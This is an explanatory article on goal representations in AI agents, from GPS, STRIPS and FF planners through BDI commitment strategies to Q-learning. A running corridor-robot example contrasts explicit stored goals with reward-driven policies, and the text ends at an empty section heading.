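# Goal representations in AI agents, from symbolic planning to reinforcement learning

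## What it means for an agent to represent a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a game-playing program. A goal is a condition of the world that an agent acts to bring about. A goal representation is the part of the agent that stands for this condition and affects its actions. It may be a logical formula, a list of numbers, an image, a sentence or a pattern of activity in a neural network. Symbolic planners, which researchers began building in the 1950s, work out their actions from a stored description of the outcome. Some agents have no goal representation. A reinforcement learning program adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible, and it may reach an outcome reliably without storing any description of it.

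A robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to show the difference. The robot can step one cell left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into an end wall. Some examples add a parcel that it can pick up, carry and put down. Suppose an engineer wants the robot in cell 5. She could give it a table that lists a step for each cell, with "right" in every row. Or she could store the number 5 in its memory, with a rule to compare that number with the current cell, step towards it and stop when the two match. The table robot and the target robot would both walk from cell 2 to cell 5, and nobody could tell them apart by watching the walk.

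### Three definitions of a goal

The psychologists Elliot and Fryer complained in 2008 that their field used the word "goal" widely but rarely defined it. They defined a goal as a cognitive representation of a future object that an organism has committed itself to approaching or avoiding, a definition that *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) quotes and criticises. An image of something that does not yet exist has to guide the organism and causally influence what it does now. A direct response to a present stimulus does not qualify. By this standard the table robot has no goal, because each row of its table links a present cell to a step and no row refers to a later state.

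Ramnerö and Törneke doubt that a goal can be a representation. They argue that a representation must correspond to something, and the future has no properties yet for it to correspond to. Part of this difficulty goes away if a goal is a condition rather than a picture of a future event. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as an equivalence set of world states that an agent in a given situation desires to achieve through its own action. The states in the set differ only in ways that do not matter. In the corridor with the parcel, the robot may stand in any of five cells, and the parcel may lie in any of five cells or be in the robot's grip, which makes 30 states. The goal "the parcel lies in cell 4" covers five of them, one for each cell where the robot might be standing. The robot can describe all five in the terms it already uses for the present. *In search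 of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge* makes the same point about minds in general. It holds that goals and beliefs are one kind of representation put to two uses, and that the two must be able to match, because otherwise an agent could never believe its goal was satisfied.

That matching is central to Rolf and Asada's account. An agent with the goal of having a sandwich also needs some way to detect whether it has one. They call the detection of an action's effects self-detection, and they require that goal and effect share a common frame of reference. In the control of movement the comparison takes a simple form:

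r = −‖x* − f(a)‖² + e(a)

Here x* is the goal, f(a) is the outcome of action a, and e(a) is a penalty for the action itself. If the goal is cell 5 and a walk ends in cell 3, the first term is −(5 − 3)² = −4. It rises to 0 when the outcome matches the goal.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from Elliot and Fryer and define a goal in a form that a programmer can implement, as a pair g = (z, R). Here z is an embedding, a compact list of numbers that encodes the goal, and R is a goal-achievement function, which returns whether, or how nearly, a state satisfies the goal. For "the parcel lies in cell 4", z could be the number 4, and R could return 1 when the parcel lies in cell z and 0 otherwise. The number has no meaning without the function. If R checked the robot's position instead, the same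 4 would encode the goal "the robot is in cell 4". If R takes z as a second input, alongside the state, one function can serve all five cells.

The pair also covers goals that are hard to express as a set of states to be reached. Colas and colleagues allow a goal to constrain several consecutive states, so "stay out of cell 1" can be a condition on every state along the way. Elliot and Fryer's "avoid" needs something of this kind. But having the pair doesn't commit an agent to pursuing the goal. An embedding and its function can sit in memory unused, and *In search of a principled theory* calls such a thing a goal even before anyone pursues it. Rolf and Asada separate stored goals from active ones, and only an active goal can explain what the agent is doing now. In their account, any one system inside an agent has a single active goal at a time, which the present context selects.

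### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model a problem like the corridor as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't change those probabilities. Without the parcel, the corridor has five states and two actions, and a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 1. On a slippery floor, that probability might be 0.9, with a 0.1 chance of staying put.

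The reward function assigns a number to every transition. Let it give 1 for the step that enters cell 5 and 0 for any other step, and let the attempt, or episode, end on arrival. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes; the table robot's policy is "always right". The discounted return adds up the rewards that follow from a given moment and gives later ones less weight:

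return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks right from cell 3 receives rewards of 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9.

A value function estimates how much total reward, normally discounted in this way, an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. Under "always right", the values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under "always left", all four are 0 because the robot never arrives. A value function can also rate single actions. If the robot in cell 3 first steps left and then always moves right, it needs four steps instead of two, and the return drops from 0.9 to 0.729.

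No part of this model is labelled "goal". Cell 5 matters only because the agent receives a reward for stepping into it. According to Colas and colleagues, the agent in a traditional problem has no access to the reward function, only to the rewards for the transitions it experiences. Different rewards can also specify the same goal. A reward of −1 for every step until arrival would favour the same walk to cell 5, and multiplying the original reward by ten would multiply every value by ten without changing the destination.

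Rolf and Asada exclude "more reward" from the concept of a goal for a different reason, which is that it specifies no level at which the agent has achieved it. By their definition, a return of at least 0.8 is a goal, but the highest possible return, with no value given, is not. They see goals as abstract descriptions of desires that originate in a lower-level system of rewards or values, so their method, Latent Goal Analysis, tries to recover goals from rewards. In *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) stress the opposite dependence, in which a person's goal helps determine what counts as a reward. For example, a runner's satisfaction after a marathon depends on the finishing time the runner had set as a goal. Either dependence is possible in machines. An engineer can write a reward with one fixed outcome in mind, or a goal-achievement function can compute the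 reward from whichever goal is current. It is a separate question whether rewards can express every goal, as they can according to the reward hypothesis.

The designer's training objective is also distinct. It is the quantity that a training procedure alters the policy to increase, for instance the average return over all starting cells. In AI, as Molinaro and Collins note, the engineer typically sets the reward function to solve a specific problem. The objective explains how the robot's table of steps came about, but it need not be anywhere in the robot. Once training is over, the engineer can delete both the reward function and the objective, and the table will still take the robot to cell 5.

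A wish is a desired state that the agent cannot bring about by acting, such as Rolf and Asada's example of a sunny day. Whether a state is a goal or a wish depends on the agent's abilities as well as on the state. "The parcel lies in cell 4" can be a goal for a robot with a gripper but only a wish for a robot without one. Colas and colleagues also distinguish goals from tasks, defining a task as one complete Markov decision process. If someone waxes the corridor floor, the robot's actions have different effects, so it faces a new task with the same goal.

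### Achieving, seeking and being directed by a goal

The biologist David McFarland's *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008) sorts systems by the role a goal plays in them, and the blog post *Goal attaining systems* (2011) summarises his three categories. A goal-achieving system recognises when it has reached the goal state, though the recognition can be implicit, as in a doorbell buzzer. A goal-seeking system moves towards a goal state without recognising that it is doing so, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. A goal-directed system has a representation of the goal state, and its behaviour serves to bring that state about. *Guilty Robots* (2009), a short review of the book, adds that a goal-achieving robot may change its behaviour, for instance by stopping, once it has achieved the goal. A corridor robot that wanders at random and halts on cell 5 would be goal-achieving, the table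 robot is goal-seeking, and the target robot is goal-directed.

A ball rolling downhill can appear to seek a goal without representing one. In *7.9 INTENTIONS*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky observes that such a ball seems to try to get around the obstacles in its path, but that the impression of intention exists only in the watcher's mind. Sending the ball somewhere else requires reshaping the slope, because there is nothing in the ball to adjust. Persistence is therefore poor evidence of a goal representation. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* raises a related problem for the systems theories that grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. These theories identify goal-directed systems by their tendency to seek or maintain some end state. A pendulum returning to rest has that tendency, but Bedau considers it obviously not goal-directed.

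The thermostat is harder to classify. *Goal attaining systems* lists it as goal-directed, next to human planning. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks the goal adds nothing to the explanation. He says that the thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, rather than that the thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68. A single mechanism accounts for the switching, and 68 degrees need not appear as a goal. His description would be complete if the factory had sealed the thermostat at 68 degrees and left off the dial. But turning a dial to 72 moves the switching points to 70 and 74, so a description that covers all settings has to mention the dial, whose position represents the desired temperature. Whether a thermostat represents a goal therefore depends on how it works. Even one with a dial represents its goal only in a thin sense that requires no beliefs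 or desires.

A car's route planner clearly represents a goal. It stores the destination separately from its map and its estimate of the car's position, searches the map for a route, and searches again if the driver misses a turn. If the driver enters a new destination, the route changes but the map does not. The planner can also detect arrival, because it records position and destination in the same coordinates.

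### Three tests

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any agent. Can an observer read the goal from the agent? Can someone change the goal while everything else stays fixed? Does the agent's behaviour then follow the new goal? For the target robot, the answer to all three is yes. Its memory holds a 5, which an engineer can overwrite with a 2. If the robot is standing in cell 4, it then walks left and stops in cell 2. The table robot has no separate goal entry to read or overwrite. To send it to cell 2, the engineer has to work out the right step for each cell herself and rewrite the table, which amounts to building a new policy.

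Being able to read a number in a robot's memory is weak evidence that the number represents a goal. An engineer could store a 5 in the table robot's memory where no rule uses it, and the robot would keep stepping right even if someone changed the number. A number can also affect the robot's actions without standing for a destination, for example if overwriting it made the robot freeze or wander. The third question is therefore whether changing the number produces behaviour that suits the new goal, preferably from several starting cells, since a robot may end up in the right place by luck.

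Experimenters can rarely rewrite an animal's goal directly, so they change the value of an outcome instead. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, describe the standard procedure, reward devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then pairs the same food with a treatment that causes nausea and returns the rat to the lever. A rat that acts from habit presses as before, while a rat whose pressing depends on the expected food holds back, which rats are able to do. Verschure and colleagues hold that goal-directed action needs both knowledge of what one's actions cause and a representation of the desired outcome. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, reports a similar pair of criteria from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, one for belief and one for desire. Devaluation is a somewhat weaker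 test than overwriting the target robot's number, because it shows that an action stops when its outcome loses value but not whether the animal could take up an arbitrary new goal.

Behaviour analysts, who explain what people and animals do by its past consequences, would question the attempt to define goal representation. Ramnerö and Törneke quote B. F. Skinner's reading of the sentence "I am looking for my glasses" as short for something like "when I have done this in the past, I have found my glasses", which does not refer to a current goal. McFarland himself, in the debate volume *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal. Skinner's translation works well for a table robot that learned its steps from rewards, since the robot steps right because stepping right has been rewarded. It works badly for a target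 robot that has never been in cell 2 but goes there as soon as the number in its memory changes. Ramnerö and Törneke, who write as behaviour analysts, see a similar gap in their own tradition when people pursue goals such as world peace, which have no obvious counterpart in anyone's experience.

The tests separate two kinds of goal. An explicit goal sits in a part of the agent that someone can read and change without retraining or rebuilding the agent. An implicit goal describes what an agent's behaviour achieves, but nobody knows of a separate part that represents it. Implicit goals are often ambiguous. "Reach cell 5", "reach the right-hand wall" and "get as far as possible from cell 1" all fit the table robot equally well, and nothing in its table settles which is correct. The classification also depends on what investigators have found so far. The robot's table has only five rows, so anyone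 can check that it holds no hidden target. Nobody can check a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers in the same way, so investigators may later find a readable and changeable representation of a goal that now counts as implicit.

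## How symbolic planners store goals and use them to choose actions

Symbolic planners are designed to store explicit goals. They describe the world in discrete symbols, such as logical statements, and search for a sequence of actions that would make a stored goal true. The target robot in the corridor chooses its steps by comparing its stored goal with the current cell. The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early attempt to use that kind of comparison for many different problems. Newell and Simon, who developed GPS with J. C. Shaw, described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958).

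### Goals and subgoals in the General Problem Solver

GPS works on problems made up of objects and operators. An object might be a logical expression or the layout of a puzzle, and an operator turns one object into another. A goal is a data structure in the program's memory. It records what would count as attaining the goal, and it has links to the goal it serves and to its own subgoals. There are three types:

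- *Transform A into B.* GPS compares the two objects. If they match, it has attained the goal. Otherwise it sets up a subgoal to reduce a difference between them, and then another to transform the result into B.
- *Reduce a difference between A and B.* GPS looks up the difference in a table that lists the operators relevant to it, and sets up a subgoal to apply one of them.
- *Apply an operator to A.* If A has the form that the operator requires, GPS applies it and obtains a new object. If A has the wrong form, GPS sets up a subgoal to reduce that difference first.

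A published trace shows GPS working on a logic problem. It has to transform R ∧ (¬P → Q), which reads "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, or "Q or P, and R". The operators are rules for rewriting expressions. GPS finds that the two main parts are in the wrong order. Its table links this difference to a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and applying the rule gives (¬P → Q) ∧ R. GPS then sets up a new transform goal, to turn this expression into the target. The right-hand parts now match, but the left-hand part has an "if-then" where the target has an "or".

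The table lists several rules for changing a connective. GPS first tries one that turns ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B) into A ∨ B. That rule needs an "and" in its input, so GPS would first have to change the "if-then" into an "and". Because this subgoal is no easier than the original change of connective, GPS rejects it and goes back to the table. The rule that rewrites A → B as ¬A ∨ B applies directly and gives (P ∨ Q) ∧ R, and one more swap produces the target.

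This procedure is means-ends analysis. The goals form a tree, so a reader can trace each operator in the finished solution back to the difference it was meant to reduce. The rule against subgoals harder than their parents keeps the tree from growing downwards forever, but it means GPS cannot solve a problem whose only solution requires a harder subgoal. GPS also depends on its table, so someone has to work out which differences matter in logic, and which operators affect them, before the program can use a goal.

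### STRIPS and the parcel in the corridor

A robot's surroundings are harder to write down than a line of logic. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, pointed out that a simple list or matrix is usually enough for a puzzle, while a robot needs a large number of facts about its own position, objects, open spaces and boundaries. Their program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, stores these facts as logical statements, which together make up its model of the world. The goal is a logical formula too. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give the example of a robot that has to fetch a box from the next room:

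(∃x) [BOX(x) ∧ INROOM(x, R1)]

The formula is true when some object x is a box and is in room R1. It doesn't specify which box or where the robot should end up, so many states satisfy it.

Stating what an action does turned out to be awkward in logic. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the effects of actions were logical statements as well, and Green's system also needed statements about everything an action left alone, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. This is the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it with a convention. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, a delete list of statements that stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. STRIPS assumes that every other statement stays as it was. The corridor needs three operators:

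| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| step(x, y) | robot in x; x next to y | robot in x | robot in y |
| pick-up(x) | robot in x; parcel in x | parcel in x | robot holds parcel |
| put-down(x) | robot in x; robot holds parcel | robot holds parcel | parcel in x |

Suppose the robot is in cell 1, the parcel is in cell 3, and the goal is "parcel in cell 1". STRIPS uses a theorem prover to check whether the goal follows from its model. The proof fails because the model lacks the statement "parcel in cell 1". An operator is relevant if its add list would let the proof continue, and put-down(1) qualifies. Its preconditions, that the robot is in cell 1 and holds the parcel, become a subgoal. The robot is already in cell 1 but holds nothing. Pick-up(3) would give it the parcel, but requires the robot to be in cell 3. Step(2, 3) would move it there from cell 2,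 and step(1, 2) would move it to cell 2. The preconditions of step(1, 2) hold now, so STRIPS has worked back from the goal to an action the robot can take.

STRIPS then works forwards. It applies step(1, 2), step(2, 3) and pick-up(3) to its model and tests the subgoal for put-down(1) again. The robot now holds the parcel, but step(1, 2) deleted "robot in cell 1", so STRIPS has to add step(3, 2) and step(2, 1) before put-down(1) completes a plan of six actions. At several points more than one operator is relevant. For example, step(4, 3) would also put the robot in cell 3. The search therefore branches into a tree, as it does in GPS.

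STRIPS borrowed GPS's strategy of finding differences and the operators relevant to them, but it does not need a handwritten table to connect the two. The unfinished proof supplies the difference, and the add lists show which operators would remove it. STRIPS can therefore use the designer's description of what each action does to work out which goals the action helps achieve.

The finished plan is only a list of operators, and a robot that simply ran through it would be more fragile than the table robot, which at least steps the right way after someone has moved it. Fikes and colleagues therefore stored each plan with a record of why each operator was in it, and a second program, PLANEX, used this record to supervise the robot. For every point in the plan, the record shows which statements must be true for the remaining operators to work. If someone hands the robot the parcel while the robot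 is in cell 2, the conditions for "step(2, 1), put-down(1)" hold and the robot can skip straight to those operators. Fikes and colleagues also replaced the specific names in the stored plans with variables. In their hypothetical example, a robot plans to push a box under a window so that it can climb up and close the window. It finds a different box already there, and PLANEX continues the plan with that one.

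### Guidance computed from the goal

Relevance narrows the choice of operators, but a planner with several branches open also needs to know which is closest to the goal. From the late 1990s, the most successful planners estimated this distance from the goal and the operators alone. Such an estimate is a heuristic. A well-known example is the one in FF, short for Fast-Forward, which Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, describe. They treat a state S as the set of statements that are true in it. If the preconditions of an action o are in S, the action leads to the state

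(S ∪ add(o)) \ del(o)

To apply an action, the planner adds everything on the action's add list to the state and then removes everything on its delete list. FF estimates a state's distance from the goal by solving a simpler problem in which every delete list is empty, so facts that are true stay true. A plan for this simpler problem is called a relaxed plan, and the state's heuristic value is the number of actions in the relaxed plan that FF finds from it.

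In the parcel problem, FF first works forwards in layers to find what could become true. At the start the robot is in cell 1 and the parcel is in cell 3. After one layer of actions the robot can also be in cell 2, and after two it can also be in cell 3. After three layers it can hold the parcel. It is also still in cell 1, since no step in the relaxed problem deletes that statement, so put-down(1) is possible in the fourth layer. FF then works back from the goal and collects the actions it needs: step(1, 2), step(2, 3), pick-up(3) and put-down(1). The estimate is 4 actions, but the real plan takes 6 because it includes the two steps back to cell 1.

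Along the real plan, the heuristic's estimates are 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, while the true distances are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The estimate is exact once the robot reaches the parcel, but it stays at 4 on the way there because each step towards the parcel removes one action from the relaxed plan and adds one for the journey home. When the estimate stops falling, FF searches all the states one action away, then two, and so on, until it finds one with a lower estimate. Here it has to look three actions ahead.

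A crude estimate is still useful if the planner can compute it quickly for each new state. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that the time needed to find a relaxed plan grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas planning in general is far harder. An action that serves two purposes also appears only once in the relaxed plan. The older planner HSP, by Bonet and Geffner, used the same simplification but estimated the number of actions for each goal separately and added the estimates, so if two parcels lay in cell 3 it would count the walk there twice. FF outperformed every other fully automatic system at the planning competition in 2000. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) reports that in the 2004 competition, 12 of the 13 planners that did not guarantee shortest plans used heuristics based on relaxed plans.

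To explain this success, Hoffmann analysed 30 standard families of test problems, assuming an ideal version of the heuristic that always finds the shortest relaxed plan. In 24 of the families, the heuristic never misses a dead end, which is a state from which the goal is unreachable. In 12 of those, a planner can also escape every flat stretch and every local minimum within a fixed number of steps, however large the problem. The corridor would not be among the 12, because its flat stretch grows with the distance to the parcel. It is also easy to build a problem in which the heuristic misses a dead end because a relaxed plan still exists. If the floor of cell 2 collapsed after the robot had crossed it once, the robot could never bring the parcel back, but FF would still report a distance of 4, since ignoring the delete lists keeps the floor intact. Hoffmann's results explain why the method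 did well on the problems researchers were using, but they don't show that it would do well on problems with many irreversible actions.

Planners can also get guidance from a goal without ignoring delete lists. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) presents a planner that breaks a problem into smaller ones according to which things depend on which. In a delivery problem, for example, a parcel can change its location only if a vehicle is in the right place, while a vehicle can move regardless of the parcels. Fast Downward uses these smaller problems to estimate the distance to the goal. It won the main non-optimising track of the 2004 competition.

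When a goal has several parts, a planner can either protect the parts it has already achieved or allow later actions to undo them. If the goal is "parcel in cell 1 and robot in cell 5", a planner that sends the robot to cell 5 first will have to move it away again to deliver the parcel. In *The Value of Goal Commitment in Planning*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) add "commit" actions to the problem, after which an achieved part must stay achieved for the rest of that branch of the search. Committing to the parcel's position first shortens the search. If the planner commits to the robot's position first, it reaches a dead end, but it can return to a branch without that commitment. In many of the domains they tested, planners built for speed found better solutions faster with these actions.

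### When an agent keeps or drops its goal

A goal stays fixed while a planner searches. Once the robot is moving, somebody else may deliver the parcel, or throw it away. Commitment in this wider sense means the conditions under which an agent keeps a goal or drops it. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to state these conditions exactly. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate their central definition, the persistent goal, for an agent x and a condition p:

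P-GOAL(x, p) = CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, always ¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p))

An agent has a persistent goal p if it has chosen that p will be true later, believes that p is false now, and will not give up this choice until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. A robot with the persistent goal "parcel in cell 1" keeps trying until it believes the parcel is there or can never get there, even if another errand becomes more attractive.

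Cohen and Levesque define an intention to act as a persistent goal to have done the action while believing one was about to do it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out that a robot that has just stepped right on purpose therefore can't intend to step right again, because it would have to believe that it had not just done so. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each intention to an outcome, so the robot intends one step in order to be in cell 2 and the next in order to be in cell 3. Singh also showed that under the theory's assumptions a persistent goal could come true without the agent doing anything about it. The repair is to assume that agents do not put off acting forever.

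Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents build on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the outcomes it would favour, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) reserve the word "goal" for desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent with one another and that it believes it can achieve. Their logic also distinguishes goals from side effects. An agent may intend to have a tooth filled and believe that pain always comes with it, without having pain as a goal.

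Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies, which differ in when an agent drops an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible, which is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal. An open-minded agent gives up when the outcome is no longer one of its goals. If someone burns the parcel, the blindly committed robot keeps looking for it and the single-minded robot stops. If the customer cancels the order, only the open-minded robot stops.

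Commitment to a plan helps an agent in a changing environment avoid spending its time deliberating after every step, but an agent that never reconsiders may continue with a plan that no longer makes sense. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a compromise in OASIS, an air-traffic system then in trials at Sydney airport. OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several for shared tasks. The agent that decided the landing order kept to its schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. It did not recalculate the schedule just because the wind changed, although classical decision theory would require it to.

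The program that runs such an agent repeats a cycle in which it collects new events, selects from the available options, adds the selected ones to its intentions, acts, and then removes whatever it has achieved or can no longer achieve. In practical versions, the agent usually picks from a library of plans written by programmers, rather than building a plan from individual actions as STRIPS does. Each plan in the library has a triggering event, a precondition, and a list of actions and subgoals. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) still uses the basic cycle. Each plan also has a goal condition, and the agent begins every cycle by checking these conditions against its beliefs and dropping the goals it has already achieved.

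An agent that drops a goal still has to decide what to do next. Goal reasoning research studies agents that formulate, select and manage their own goals while they act. Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013) collected papers from a workshop on the subject in *Goal Reasoning* and acknowledged that no mature application existed yet. In one of the papers, Robert Bobrow and colleagues tested a simulated driver that hits a patch of ice while turning a corner. The first version, whose goal was fixed on the route, responded to the loss of grip by turning the wheel further and crashed into a building. The second version compared the car's movement with its predictions. When they disagreed, it suspended the route goal and prioritized regaining control and avoiding a crash. It missed the turn, stopped safely, planned a new route, and drove around the ice the next time. The test covers only one scenario, but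 the comparison is fair for that scenario because the two versions differ only in whether the driver can switch goals.

The driver's designers had given it the safety goals in advance, but other systems generate replacement goals themselves. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes a method by Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso that scores candidate goals by their distance from the original goal, their consistency with the actions already taken and the effort needed to reach them. If a shelf fell across cell 1 while the robot was carrying the parcel left, "parcel in cell 2" would score better than "parcel in cell 5" on all three measures. *NavHarness* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that follow spoken or written directions. When the agent comes to an unexpected stairway and its current local goal no longer fits the scene, it replaces that goal with returning to the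 corridor. The original instruction limits what the new goal can be.

### What the designers supplied, and the three tests

All these systems rely on a description of the world that people wrote for them. Helmert gives part of one for a small delivery problem with two parcels, three cars and a truck. The description contains 35 statements that can be true or false, such as "parcel 1 is at location A", along with the starting state, the goal and an operator for each way of driving, loading or unloading. Fast Downward can condense the 35 statements into six variables, one for each parcel and vehicle, but it can't add a fact the designer left out. Language models can now solve some planning problems from an ordinary written description, but a classical planner needs exact definitions of its goal, its action model and its predicates (the properties and relations it can represent). If the corridor's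 description has no predicate for "wet", nobody can give the robot the goal of keeping the parcel dry. In the 1980s, Philip Agre, David Chapman and Rodney Brooks objected to making behaviour depend on such stored plans and goals.

Within the limits of its description, a planner passes the three tests from the corridor. Anyone who knows the predicates can read the goal formula. An engineer can replace "parcel in cell 1" with "parcel in cell 5" without changing the operators or the starting state. FF then computes a new relaxed plan of six actions, and the real plan also has six and ends with the parcel in cell 5. The planner's estimates change with the goal because it computes them from the goal each time, whereas the cell values in the reinforcement learning version of the corridor would not adjust because they were calculated for one particular reward.

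However, overwriting the goal formula after STRIPS has produced its list of operators has no effect on the robot unless a program reads the formula again and makes a new plan. If an engineer gives a BDI agent a goal for which its library has no plan, the agent can store the goal but not act on it, so its behaviour follows new goals only as far as its programmers foresaw them. A system can also be described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without storing its goals separately. Rao and Georgeff note that such a system could generate its objectives as it needs them, and need not have a data structure for each attitude. They chose separate structures partly because these make a system easier to build, check and communicate with.

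A planner can also fail to reach its goal for reasons unrelated to how it represents the goal. If the robot slides two cells at a time on a waxed floor, the action model's description of step(x, y) is wrong, and the parcel may end up in the wrong place. Correcting that description fixes the problem without changing the goal.

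## How machine learning came to rely on rewards instead of stored goals

A planner can take on a new goal because people write its goal formula separately from its operators. Most learning systems have neither a goal formula nor operators. Their designers express what they want as a number, and a training procedure uses that number to adjust the system. Once trained, the system can run without the number or the training procedure.

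A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, is a simple case. Suppose it has to tell whether a camera image of the corridor shows the parcel. For each training image, it outputs a probability, and a loss function measures how wrong that probability is. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Training repeatedly adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. The trained classifier turns images into probabilities, but no part of it represents the goal of being right.

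Reinforcement learning gives the system less information. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. It finds out only the immediate reward and the next state, so it has to try actions to discover what they lead to.

### Q-learning in the corridor

Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989, shows how a reward can produce purposeful behaviour without a stored goal. The robot keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each cell s and action a. The number estimates the discounted return from taking that action and then choosing the best actions afterwards. After every step, the robot corrects one entry:

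Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new cell, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that cell, or 0 if the episode has ended. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. If the floor isn't slippery, α can be 1, and the new estimate replaces the old one.

As before, the reward is 1 for entering cell 5 and γ is 0.9. All entries start at 0, and the robot happens to walk right from cell 1 to cell 5. The first three steps change nothing, since the reward and the entries for the next cell are all 0. The last step makes Q(4, right) equal to 1. On a second walk, Q(3, right) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A third walk brings Q(2, right) to 0.81, and a fourth brings Q(1, right) to 0.729. Once the robot has also tried stepping left often enough, the table looks like this:

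| Cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

The higher entry in each row is the value of the cell, and it is always the entry for "right". In general, the entries converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

If the engineer then moves the goal to cell 1, entering cell 1 earns 1 and ends the episode, while entering cell 5 earns nothing. A robot in cell 2 is one step from the new goal, but it steps right because its stored value for that move, 0.81, is still higher than the 0.656 for stepping left. With learning off, it would never reach cell 1. With learning on, α set to 1 and ties broken to the left, it walks to cell 5, finds no reward, and moves back and forth while the old values shrink. It first enters cell 1 on its eleventh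 step. Even then, the stored value for stepping right from cell 3 is higher than the value for stepping left, so a robot starting there would go the wrong way.

The target robot would have needed one step. It stores the number for its destination separately from its rule for moving, whereas each entry in the Q-table combines facts about the corridor, which haven't changed, with facts about the reward, which have. Some reinforcement learners store the two kinds of facts separately. Richard Sutton's Dyna learns a model of transitions and rewards and uses it to make extra updates to the table. Kaelbling and colleagues report that on a grid of 3,277 states, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to converge and Dyna needed 62,000. If the reward moved, Dyna could reuse what it had learned about transitions, but it would still have to find the new reward by trial and error unless an engineer overwrote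 its reward estimates. Kaelbling also built a table with the goal as an extra index.

### What a reward offered that a goal formula did not

Q-learning needs no description of what actions do. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that planning algorithms require a model of state transitions in advance and, with few exceptions, assume that each action has one certain outcome. Suppose a step right on a slippery corridor floor succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The value of cell 4 falls from 1 to about 0.99, and that of cell 3 from 0.9 to about 0.88. A Q-learning robot with a small, shrinking α arrives at these values by averaging over its successes and slips, without being given the probability.

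Rewards can also rank outcomes that a goal doesn't distinguish. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid. If the goal is only to reach the flag, an agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves the start fail equally. A reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire ranks walking into the fire below staying at the start, and it lets an agent weigh a short, risky route against a long, safe one. But the designer has to choose the numbers, and Michael Littman and colleagues have remarked on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

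Relying on rewards also made it harder to handle problems with many states. Reinforcement learning theory in the 1990s mostly assumed that a computer could list every state and store it in memory, while a planner could work with logical descriptions of states it had never listed.

### The case against stored plans

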